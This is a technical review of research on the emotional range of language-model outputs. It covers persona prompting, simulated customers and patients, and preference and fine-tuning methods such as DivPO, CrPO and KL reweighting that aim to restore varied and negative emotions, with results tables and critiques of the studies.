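Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, tested whether a prompt can control the emotion of an answer. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 40 factual questions and 40 subjective, more open-ended ones, at temperature 0. When the prompt contained no emotional instruction, a classifier labeled 55 of the 80 answers neutral, 23 joyful, 1 angry and 1 fearful. Almost all the joyful answers were to subjective questions, where they slightly outnumbered neutral ones.

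The researchers then requested an answer to every question in each of Ekman's six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise), which gave 480 answers per prompt. They scored each prompt by how well the classifier's labels matched the requested emotions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction to express the emotion | 0.738 |
| Best persona, a man called Paul | 0.739 |
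| Instruction plus a request to explain how the answer expresses the emotion | 0.533 |
| Six examples written by people | 0.785 |
| Six examples written by another model | 0.605 |
| Fine-tuning on 96 human-written examples | 0.743 |

The best persona did no better than naming the emotion. The others, which included an expert in expressing emotions and two well-known emotion researchers, mostly lowered the score. Human-written examples did best, but the result depended heavily on the choice of examples. Another set of six, written by a different person for a different question, scored 0.645.

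Accuracy fell only slightly. Without emotional instructions, all the factual answers were correct. With the best persona or the best examples, 6 of 240 answers were not correct, because the model expressed the emotion by failing to answer. In one reply, it expressed sadness about not knowing the chemical formula for table salt. The fine-tuned model got 23 wrong and often repeated itself.

Explicit instructions can bring back emotions that are missing from a model's default answers. However, the variety in this experiment came from the researchers, who requested six emotions equally often. At temperature 0, the model gave one answer per request, so the study doesn't show how many ways it can express anger. The classifier may also favor answers that name an emotion outright, and the researchers requested no mixed emotions. The model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is also several generations old.

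### Different lives, same behavior

Developers who need many characters for a game or a simulation often have a model invent them, with varied jobs, families and hobbies. In *PERSONAWEAVER*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) tested whether such characters also behave differently from one another. They asked each character to agree or disagree with ten moral statements, such as that stealing is wrong, and to answer ten questions, such as "What's your dream job?"

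The characters overwhelmingly agreed with the statements and answered the questions helpfully. The researchers then told the model to vary the characters' values and ways of interacting. This added more about values to the character descriptions, but GPT-4o's characters were still mostly compassionate, loyal and dutiful.

PersonaWeaver, the researchers' own system, assigns characters' behavior by random draw instead of leaving it to the model. People curated a list of eight moral positions, from caring to ruthlessly selfish, and a list of eight ways to react to a question: refusing, deflecting, hesitating, answering, volunteering extra details, joking, turning hostile and commenting on being asked. For each character, a program draws one item from each list and combines them with facts about the character's life. A final check repairs impossible combinations, such as a child who works as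 an engineer.

With these instructions, the characters disagreed with moral statements more often and sometimes refused or dodged questions. Their replies also shifted from strongly positive toward neutral and negative in all three models tested. When asked about a dream job, one GPT-4o character described a small café-bookstore if told to answer directly, but declined to discuss it when assigned a different reaction.

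The shift toward negative replies results partly from the instructions, since about one character in eight is told to be hostile. The shift toward neutral replies would help an assistant that is too cheerful in conversation, but aligned models already write too much neutral prose in fiction. The sentiment classifier can't distinguish hostility from gloom. The program draws every reaction equally often, which produces variety, but there is no evidence that people react in those proportions.

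Some models ignored the less cooperative roles. GPT-4o fully followed every type of reaction at least 87% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 at least 91%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, fully followed the instruction to deflect only 31% of the time and the instruction to comment on the question only 13% of the time. One annotator also rated the plausibility of 50 GPT-4o characters per method from 0 to 5. PersonaWeaver's characters averaged 4.82, slightly below the other methods' averages of 4.98 to 5.00.

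Qraitem and colleagues also warn that pushing for varied behavior can produce offensive or unsafe characters. Such characters make safety harder to measure, too. A character who says a question is none of your business is following instructions, but a simple refusal classifier would count the reply as a refusal by the assistant.

Giving the model a real person's history doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They gave models a user's profile and past behavior and asked them to predict what the user did next, including what they wrote to customer service. The histories did help predict actions such as likes and purchases. Qwen3-235B's score on these fell from 0.26 to 0.12 when the researchers removed a user's history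 or swapped in someone else's.

Real customers often wrote angry, strongly negative messages to customer service, while the simulated users' messages still clustered around neutral and positive. The simulated users were also hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues divided how much each user's behavior varied over time by how much it differed from other users' behavior. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users, who resembled themselves much more than they resembled each other, and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users. It is based on actions such as liking and sharing, so it doesn't show that the simulated users' emotions were also alike.

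### Personas from different cultures

*Expressing Social Emotions* compares six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants. The participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The models answered each of these questions 190 times, playing the role of a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile.

Both groups of people expressed friendliness and closeness more strongly than pride and self-esteem, and the gap was larger among Latin Americans. The models also favored friendliness and closeness, but five of the six showed the largest gap for the US persona. Across positive and negative emotions together, European Americans leaned toward emotions that assert the individual. Every model playing a European American instead leaned toward emotions that connect people, and the models exaggerated the warm emotions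 in particular.

Each persona also used a narrow part of the scale. The table gives the effective number of ratings, out of a possible 6.

| Persona | People | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Mexico | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Chile | 5.3 | 3.2 |

At a higher temperature, Qwen used significantly more of the scale but matched fewer of the human patterns.

Every answer came from a model playing a persona, so the study can't show whether the personas added to the warmth. The Mexican and Chilean personas also matched people better overall when prompted in English than in Spanish. The answers were survey ratings, which may not predict how a model would write a proud or friendly character.

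### Customers who never lose patience

Simulated customers are a better test of expressed emotion because people and models can play the same role. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people and 31 models played customers contacting an AI agent about 165 airline and retail problems. GPT-4o used polite wording in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people.

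In one conversation, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human customer bluntly repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and then told the agent to add bags to the wrong booking. In another conversation, GPT-4o did express frustration, but theatrically, wondering whether it was cursed with bad luck, where the human customer just gave a name and postcode.

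The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt in 50 of the tasks, with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. The table shows the percentage of turns with each feature.

| Feature | People | Default | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
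| Expressions of uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Emotion or frustration words | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Switching to another request or approach | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The persona prompt made the simulated customer less polite, but also too uncertain and no more openly emotional. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent's success rate with the simulated customer also predicted its success rate with people less accurately, with the average error rising from 0.18 to 0.29. With only 50 tasks, the fall in emotion words may be due to just a few turns.

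Human customers hardly ever used words such as "annoyed" or "ugh", which may explain why asking for frustration did so little good. The customers' impatience seems to show up more in short answers and repetition, which a count of emotion words misses and an instruction to show frustration doesn't clearly request.

### Learning a population of customers

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, used real conversations to find a set of personas that together behave like real customers. Their method improves a program that writes personas, in a repeated cycle:

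1. The program has a language model propose several customers for the same task and decide which traits each one has, such as terseness or skepticism.
2. It expands each customer into detailed instructions, and a simulator uses them in a conversation with an agent.
3. The researchers' software measures 19 features of each conversation, such as message length, politeness and pushback. It scores how human the customers seem individually and how well they cover the range of real customers as a group.
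4. Another language model reads the scores and extracts from the best and worst conversations, and edits the program.

Without the score for the whole group, the program could reuse a single convincing customer. The resulting personas contain more instructions about behavior than biography. The simulator may have to write in lowercase, leave the order number out of the first message, or answer only one question at a time. The characters include a distracted commuter and a skeptic worried about privacy.

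For each feature, the researchers measured how much the simulated customers' distribution overlapped with real people's. The overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so 100% is a perfect match. Averaged over all 19 features, the overlap rose from 56% for the default simulator to 79% for the learned personas. The table shows each group's average values for three of the features.

| Feature | People | Learned personas | Default simulator |
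|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 9.2 | 11.4 | 54.6 |
| Rate of polite wording | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Rate of emotion words | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.100 |

The default simulator used emotion words about 12 times as often as people did, though some of the excess may come from its much longer messages. The words counted include "ugh", "annoying" and "ridiculous", so the simulated customer complained too openly, yet it was also far too polite. Making it more emotional would have made it less realistic.

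Average rates aren't enough to compare the learned personas with people. The personas' average rate of politeness nearly matched people's, but politeness was spread differently among the members of each group, and the two distributions overlapped by only 69%.

Using several personas was not enough on its own. When a model wrote ten of them in a single call, the score for covering the range of retail customers rose only from 0.05 to 0.10 with a Qwen simulator, and from 0.13 to 0.26 with a DeepSeek one. The learned personas scored about 0.6 with both simulators, as did groups of real customers.

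Independent judgments are important because the method optimizes the same features it reports. In a blind test with 87 conversations, people judged the learned customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator. An agent trained partly on conversations with the learned customers completed 36.4% of tasks with real people, compared with 29.5% for one trained only with default customers.

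The method needs real conversations of the same kind, so fiction would require a suitable collection of human stories. It can also improve one kind of behavior while making another worse. In chats with a general assistant, the learned personas reacted to the agent's mistakes much more like people do, with a similarity score of 44.2 against 15.9 for the default. But they disclosed information in a less human way, and that score fell from 62.9 to 56.4.

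### Patients whose feelings change

Simulated therapy clients and hospital patients are meant for training professionals, who need practice with people who are frightened, guarded or upset. A simple approach is to label the simulated client "resistant". *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a client resists whether the therapist is kind or dismissive. The label also makes the client equally resistant on every subject, while a real client may talk freely about sleeping badly but avoid mentioning childhood.

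PatientAct instead keeps a trust score, which starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and moves by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange. Each of the client's memories requires a minimum level of trust. If a memory of childhood rejection requires 3.5 and the therapist asks about it in the first minute, the system withholds it. The system then picks an emotional reaction, such as fear, and its strength, followed by a behavior to match. If that behavior is resistance, the client might go quiet, change the subject or push back. After four exchanges that each raise trust by 0.25, the same question could get an honest answer.

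In tests on 40 clinical situations, Sabour and colleagues found that this client resisted more realistically than clients in earlier simulators. Its anger or fear now has a cause in the conversation, which should help the emotion fit the context. But the system must work through several steps before each reply, and the results depend on trust levels and behaviors that its designers chose. Another option is to train simulated clients to resist instead of prompting them.

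In *EmoPatient*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed emotional prompt with one that changes at every turn. Their simulated patients, whose profiles were drawn from hospital records, had advanced cancer and were talking to a simulated doctor about their prognosis. One version of the patient had only the profile and the conversation. A second also had a fixed description of how patients might react to such news. In the third, called EmoPatient, another model read each exchange and set how intense the patient's next reply should be and how composed the patient should remain.

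A GPT model scored each conversation from 1 (the emotion is absent) to 5 (it dominates). Averaging the paper's results for four models gives these scores:

| Emotion | No emotional prompt | Fixed prompt | Updated each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Fear | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Emotional breakdown | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixed or conflicting feelings | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The patient's situation, having just heard a terrible prognosis, produced a good deal of fear even without emotional prompts. Breakdown depended heavily on those prompts. This suggests that describing a situation can restore the emotion it most obviously calls for, but that portraying a loss of control takes more explicit direction.

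Scores for mixed feelings hardly changed. The fixed prompt lowered the average, almost entirely because Gemini's score fell from 2.80 with no emotional prompt to 1.88. Updating the prompt at each turn raised Gemini's score to 2.53. The other three models gained 0.3 points or less from the updated prompt. The measure also counts rapid switches between emotions, so even these small gains may not come from bittersweet passages.

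These scores measure only how strongly each emotion appears, although Wu and colleagues describe them as measures of realism. No clinicians rated the conversations, and the study did not compare them with real ones. The scoring may also favor EmoPatient, because one of EmoPatient's sample lines for the most intense emotion begins "I'm terrified", and the scoring guide's example of the strongest fear uses almost the same words.

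The averages are weak evidence of range, because twenty patients who all broke down in the same way would score very well on breakdown. Some small open models couldn't use the changing instructions at all and repeated nearly identical phrases from turn to turn, whatever emotional state the other model had set.

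## Preference training that rewards diversity

Asking for an angry customer or a frightened patient in a prompt changes only that conversation, so changing what a model writes by default takes training. Olmo lost about half of its surprise–curiosity during preference optimization, and several research groups have altered this stage of training to favor varied answers. Most of them measured variety in words or meaning, not emotion. These methods can bring back a rare emotion only if the model still expresses it occasionally and the scoring doesn't penalize it.

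### How ordinary preference optimization narrows answers

In a typical DPO setup, developers sample several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Training then minimizes this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes the chosen answer more probable than the frozen copy does, or the rejected answer less probable. As in RLHF, a larger β is meant to keep the model closer to the copy.

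Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain why training for reward reduces variety. If five answers earn the same reward, a model trained only to maximize reward can always give the same one without lowering its reward. The KL penalty only partly prevents this. With β at 0.1, the exact RLHF solution given earlier multiplies the odds of a hopeful story (reward 0.82) over a bittersweet one (0.71) by about 3, and over an angry one (0.58) by about 11.

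### Choosing answers that are rare and good enough

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes which answers go into each pair:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The developer sets a percentage, ρ, of the range between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within that distance of the top score form an upper set, and answers within that distance of the bottom score form a lower set.
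3. A diversity measure rates how rare each answer is.
4. The rarest answer in the upper set becomes the chosen answer, and the most common one in the lower set becomes the rejected answer.

At ρ = 0%, the pairs are the same as in ordinary DPO. At 50%, every answer falls into one of the two sets. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of rarity: low probability under the model, infrequent words, and another language model's judgment. The method can use any measure, so a developer could measure how rare an answer's emotion is.

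The table below applies this method to an invented pool of six stories. The scores range from 0.52 to 0.82, so with ρ at 40% the upper set starts at 0.70 and the lower set ends at 0.64. The last column shows how often the model usually writes each emotion.

| Story | Reward | Set | Usual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.82 | Upper | 60% |
| Hopeful | 0.80 | Upper | 60% |
| Neutral | 0.74 | Upper | 30% |
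| Bittersweet | 0.71 | Upper | 6% |
| Angry | 0.58 | Lower | 4% |
| Hopeful | 0.52 | Lower | 60% |

Ordinary DPO would pair the best hopeful story with the worst one, which teaches the model to write better hopeful stories. DivPO would choose the bittersweet story and reject the last hopeful one. The usual shares are needed to measure rarity because the neutral and bittersweet stories would tie if rarity were counted only within the pool.

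Anger is the rarest emotion, but the angry story scores below the threshold of 0.70. Even the maximum ρ of 50% would lower the threshold only to 0.67. Suppose the reward model took 0.15 off the story's score just because it was angry. Without that deduction, the story would score 0.73, and DivPO would choose it over the bittersweet one. The diversity measure can't correct the reward model's bias, because it only ranks stories that have already passed the threshold.

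The result could be even worse if the pool didn't include the weak hopeful story. The angry story would then have the lowest score and be alone in the lower set. The narrower range of scores would also raise the upper threshold to 0.724, which excludes the bittersweet story. DivPO would choose the neutral story and reject the angry one, training the model to replace anger with neutral prose even though the method is designed to increase diversity.

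### What DivPO gained

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their main story experiment, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. They trained it on 5,000 titles, with 100 sampled answers for each, and tested it on 1,000 more. The model without DivPO training then turned each list into a one-paragraph story. They measured diversity as the number of different words across 16 answers, and scored quality with a reward model called ArmoRM.

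| Training | Words in lists | List quality | Words in stories | Story quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 0.1178 | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 921 | 0.1528 |

The 74.6% increase in story diversity reported in the paper's abstract is for lists from DivPO at 30%, compared with lists from ordinary DPO. For the stories themselves, the increase is 15%. The loss of quality also looks larger when measured with ArmoRM, which scored the DPO model's lists above the original model's 83.5% of the time, but did so for DivPO's lists only 67.7% of the time.

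The effect was larger when the model had to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. After ordinary DPO with freshly sampled answers at every step, 8.5% of these details were unique, compared with 54.1% after DivPO.

None of these tests measured emotion. The printed stories for the title "The City of Lost Sounds" suggest that rarer words don't necessarily bring new feelings. After ordinary DPO, the stories are full of fading melodies and whispers. After DivPO, they contain words such as "echoicism" and "murmuration", but they are still eerie, wistful stories about lost melodies. That mood fits the title, so other titles might have produced more emotional variety.

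### Giving unusual answers more weight

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the usual preference pairs but giving some more weight than others. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025), the method multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a score δ, which measures how much the preferred answer deviates from other answers to the same prompt. A pair whose preferred story has a δ of 0.8 therefore counts four times as much as one with a δ of 0.2.

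The weight changes how strongly the model learns a preference, but not which story it learns to prefer. If raters preferred a hopeful story to an angry one, training still favors the hopeful story, and δ measures how unusual that story is. The angry story's rarity enters the formula only if raters prefer that story in another pair.

Ismayilzada and colleagues report that Chung's method increased diversity with little loss of quality. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, got much worse results when they applied it to a Llama model using their own selection from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories posted online. Semantic distance between stories nearly doubled, and the stories covered more tones. But only 1.7% of the stories were complete, down from 72.6% for the original model, and about 60% contained comments that weren't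 part of the story. Human evaluators rated their quality 1.8 out of 5 on average. Differences in dataset or training settings could explain some of the gap between the two papers' results.

Creative Preference Optimization (CrPO) extends the weight to four scores:

L = −(λ_d δ + λ_n ν + λ_s ξ + λ_q γ) · log σ(…)

The part in σ is the same as in DPO. The λ values set how much each score matters, and each score runs from 0 to 1:

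- Diversity (δ) is the average distance in meaning between the preferred answer and the other preferred answers to the prompt.
- Novelty (ν) compares how widely an answer's own words are spread in meaning with the spread in the other answers. Because it is an absolute difference, an unusually narrow vocabulary counts as much as an unusually wide one.
- Surprise (ξ) is how improbable the answer is under a Gemma model.
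- Quality (γ) is the score from a separate reward model.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained a Llama and a Mistral model on 42,058 pairs of English answers from MuCE, a collection of more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 kinds of creativity test. At least two people rated each answer. They tested the models on new prompts, including poems and sentence completions. Each version trained on a single score did best on that score, without a considerable drop in quality. Adding the quality score to the training improved quality but reduced the gain in the other scores.

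In 320 blind comparisons of sentence completions, people judged the version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than all four baselines. Part of the improvement came from the data, because ordinary DPO on the same pairs made the model more novel, diverse and surprising than commercial models such as GPT-4o. None of the four scores measures a specific emotion, so a model could improve on all of them without expressing more anger.

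### Whether reward models mark down negative emotion

DivPO can't choose an angry response that the reward model scores too low, so it matters whether real reward models are biased against anger. The clearest evidence comes from images. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generated pictures expressing happiness and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to keep everything else the same. They then gave reward models a prompt for the negative emotion and checked how often the matching picture scored higher than the happy one. Guessing would be right half the time.

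| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (matches images to text, no preference training) | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 usually gave the happy picture a higher score for all three emotions, and did so by far the most often for anger. BLIP's results show that the requested emotions were recognizable. But the happy pictures were originals and the others were edits, so editing flaws could have lowered some of the scores.

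A bias in the reward can carry over to the model trained on it. Guo and colleagues compared Flux Dev, an image generator, with two further-trained versions, DanceFlux and PrefFlux. The reward for DanceFlux combined a general aesthetic score from HPSv2.1 with a score for matching the prompt, while PrefFlux was trained to follow complex prompts. The table shows how clearly each model's faces expressed the requested emotion, averaged over 30 prompts.

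| Generator | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| PrefFlux | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Aesthetic training improved happy faces but weakened all three negative emotions, even though the prompts asked for them. Training for prompt-following did not have this effect. If text reward models behave the same way, developers might avoid some of the damage by rewarding a story for matching the requested mood instead of for general appeal.

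The evidence from text is thinner and doesn't show the same bias. In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) estimated how each part of the RLHF objective affected emotional words in summaries, and attributed 28% of the suppression of these words to the reward and 62% to the KL penalty. But on average, the reward made words more likely, with scores of 0.42 for positive words, 0.40 for negative words and 0.35 for neutral ones. These scores give little sign of a penalty on negative emotion, at least in summaries of news articles and Reddit posts.

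A reward model trained on other preferences could score fiction differently. The test that Guo and colleagues used for images would also work for stories. A researcher would prompt for an angry story, write an angry and a hopeful version of the same plot, and check which one the reward model scores higher.

### Relaxing the KL penalty on emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues have designed a training remedy that targets emotion specifically. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* and its companion paper, they study models trained to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, with versions of the texts in eight languages. They scored each summary's sentiment and report that RLHF reduced the variance of the scores by 30–40% compared with SFT.

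Their remedy reduces the KL penalty on emotional words, which they identify with a word list or a classifier. For each token i, the penalty is multiplied by

wᵢ = 1 − γ if the token is emotional, and wᵢ = 1 otherwise

When γ is 0.3, emotional words incur 70% of the usual penalty. In the results table, β is the strength of the penalty, and ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary.

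| Training | β | Sentiment variance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 0.210 | 35.8 |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | 36.2 |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 | 36.8 |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 | 37.1 |
| RLHF, γ = 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 36.5 |
| RLHF, γ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 36.3 |

The researchers say that the remedy reduced the drift toward neutral by 18–22%, but the reduction calculated from the table is larger. RLHF at β = 0.10 lowered the variance by 0.089, and the remedy restored 0.037 or 0.046, which is 42% or 52% of the loss. The reported percentages are close to the restored variance divided by the original 0.210, so they may be shares of the original variance instead of the loss.

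Three annotators also compared 50 pairs of summaries. They gave average expressiveness scores of 3.4 for SFT, 2.1 for ordinary RLHF and 2.9 with the remedy. The remedy brought the distribution of sentiment closer to that of the source texts, so the emotion it added was not random.

The explanation for these results is harder to accept. As the penalty grows, the variance falls from 0.184 to 0.121 and then 0.073, but a stronger pull toward the reference, which is the SFT model, should eventually bring it back up to that model's 0.210. ROUGE-L also moves away from the SFT model's score. DPO has the same pattern, with variances of 0.168, 0.152 and 0.141 as β rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

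Variance is expected to fall during RLHF. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) cite work by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that a KL penalty alone doesn't preserve the reference model's diversity. But that can't explain why a stronger penalty would reduce variance further. Variance could dip at intermediate strengths and recover at higher ones, but the study didn't test values high enough to find out. The pattern could also arise if a larger β in the software meant a weaker pull toward the reference model, or if the reference model was more neutral than the SFT model. The papers provide no evidence for either.

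The study's table also doesn't support its statement that the KL penalty causes about 82% of the suppression. In the table, 82% is the negative share of the KL penalty's own effect, and the corresponding shares for the reward and another part of the training method are 58% and 75%. These figures add up to 215%, so they can't be shares of the total suppression. The companion paper's 62% is a share of the total, but that paper comes from the same line of work and has the same unexplained trend.

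The annotators' ratings are a reason to try the remedy elsewhere, but its effect on anger is unknown, because sentiment variance can rise without changing which negative emotions appear. Both papers also use γ values chosen for summaries. A short summary takes its emotion from a source text, but a story usually has no such text.

### Rewarding different tones

To build DivLM, a story model, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos first trained a base model further on 18 million tokens of fiction. They then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the weight difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions, a form of weight blending. Finally, they had the model write ten stories for each of 3,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning to reward stories that made the group more varied in genre, style, tone and names.

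A judge model labels each story's tone as humorous, somber or neutral. Ideally, a group of ten stories is split three, three and four among the tones. If eight stories are somber, one is humorous and one is neutral, each somber story gets a tone score of 0.33 and each of the others gets 0.67, so training favors underrepresented tones.

A story can earn this diversity reward only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no comments outside the story. Badly flawed stories fail outright. These checks are much less likely to penalize anger than a threshold based on a general reward model, because an angry story can pass all three.

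The table shows the main results for Llama. Tone coverage is the average share of the three tones that appeared among ten stories, and semantic distance is based on embeddings.

| Model | Tone coverage | Semantic distance | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.125 | 73% |
| After fiction training only | 72% | 0.174 | 11% |
| Reward for variety, no fiction training | 60% | 0.167 | 99% |
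| Fiction training, reward for semantic distance | 62% | 0.230 | 85% |
| DivLM | 83% | 0.226 | 99% |

The model rewarded for semantic distance produced the most varied meanings, but its tone coverage fell from 72% to 62% during that stage. This is direct evidence that training for variety in meaning can leave variety in tone unchanged or even reduce it, and a good reason to doubt that the gains from DivPO or CrPO extend to emotion.

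The tone reward also had no effect on tone when the researchers applied it to the original model, which had not been trained on fiction. Reinforcement learning can only reward stories that the model already writes, and the original model may have written too few in the missing tones. DivPO has the same limit, since its pool also comes from the model. Training on human fiction seems to have widened the model's range of stories enough for the reward to work.

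Readers of groups of five stories rated DivLM 4.0 out of 5 for quality and 3.9 for diversity, compared with a diversity rating of 3.0 for Chung's method. With a Gemma model, however, tone coverage rose only from 66% to 74%, and it had been 76% before the reinforcement learning.

The three tones are also too broad to show which emotions came back. Anger, fear and grief have no separate labels, so a model could achieve perfect tone coverage without writing any angry characters. The reward is also highest when the three tones appear equally often, which may not match their proportions in human fiction.

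### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

Olmo lost most of the conflict in its writing during SFT, before preference optimization began, so changing only the preference stage may come too late to preserve anger. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the SFT stage by separating what an answer is about from how the model writes it.

During pretraining, each document begins with a short description of its content, such as its topic, the main action and the people in it. The model learns to write these descriptions as well as the documents. During SFT, each answer also has a description, but the training ignores the model's errors in predicting it. The model therefore learns how to answer well, while its choice of content stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user makes a request, the model first writes a description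 and then an answer that fits it. In symbols, the method aims for

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

where z is a description, R is the distribution of descriptions from pretraining, and Q is the way of answering learned in SFT.

On story prompts, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap between an ordinary fine-tuned model and its base model. Springer and colleagues measured features such as genre, location and imagery, but not emotion. Adding an emotion to the description would be a natural extension. The model would then pick a register from its pretraining distribution before writing the story, without being prompted to. However, developers have to annotate pretraining data, so they can't simply apply the method to a finished assistant.

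Ordinary SFT can also increase diversity if the training examples are varied enough. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are the same, which they call a *collision*. If pᵢ is the share of answer i, the collision probability is

C = Σ pᵢ²

Dividing the model's collision probability, C, by the human one gives a ratio R. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally varied, and a higher ratio means the model repeats itself more than people do. Suppose human stories on a prompt are 40% grieving, 20% angry, 15% relieved, 15% bittersweet and 10% comic, so their C is 0.255. A model whose stories are 80% grieving and 5% each of the other four kinds has a C of 0.65, so R is about 2.5.

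The researchers proved that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that learns the human distribution closely enough must match its diversity. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, the ratios for all four came close to 1.

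Some of the models started out writing more varied computer programs than people do, and others less varied ones, and fine-tuning moved both toward the human level. This suggests that imitation does not always reduce variety, and that SFT narrows a model when its examples are narrow. Olmo's SFT data included many answers from other assistants, whose writing probably already had little conflict. Fine-tuning on human fiction could have the opposite effect, though Skobelev and colleagues did not test stories or emotions. A ratio of 1 would not be enough to show success either, because C, like entropy, does not depend on which emotion has which share.

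### Training therapy clients to resist

Training can also target a behavior that prompts produce poorly. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built ResistClient, a simulated therapy client that can avoid a question, get defensive or become emotional. They started with 1,849 Chinese counseling conversations and had a DeepSeek model rewrite client replies at points where a real client might resist. Professional counselors checked the labels for the clients' reactions. The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the conversations.

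In a second stage, the model reasoned about the client's history and current state and decided how to react before replying. Reinforcement learning rewarded it according to counselors' ratings of both the reasoning and the reply. The counselors judged whether a reaction was believable, unlike a general preference score, so a hostile reply could earn a high reward.

An F1 score that counts both missed and unnecessary resistance measured whether models resisted at the right moments. The prompted Qwen model scored 41.7 and GPT-5.1 scored 61.0. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score to 68.3, and reinforcement learning raised it to 74.4. The prompted Qwen model resisted more often than ResistClient, but frequently at the wrong time.

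In full counseling sessions, ResistClient cooperated in 60.8% of its replies, compared with 87.9% for a client that had only a prompted profile. Adding random emotions to a client's replies lowered cooperation to 78.6%, but counselors rated that client's realism at an average of 1.95 out of 3, compared with 2.39 for ResistClient. An older method that made clients less receptive had a cooperation rate close to ResistClient's, at 62.3%, and was slightly more consistent with the client's profile. But it tended to repeat the same kind of resistance, and it scored 2.01 for realism.

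A client can resist without anger, for example by calmly changing the subject. The scoring may also favor ResistClient, because the correct moments to resist came from the same rewritten dataset that supplied its training examples. The counselors' realism ratings are less open to this objection, but few counselors took part.

### Tests of instructions and refusals

DivLM has the most relevant test of instruction-following. Its stories followed the prompt 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the original Llama model and 83.4% for Chung's method in the same experiment. Lanchantin and colleagues checked only simple format rules. In their task of inventing people, the best version of DivPO raised valid output from 45.5% to 99.8%, but ordinary DPO did equally well. The summary studies used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference and doesn't test whether a model obeys other instructions.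 ResistClient was tested on playing a client but not on following general requests.

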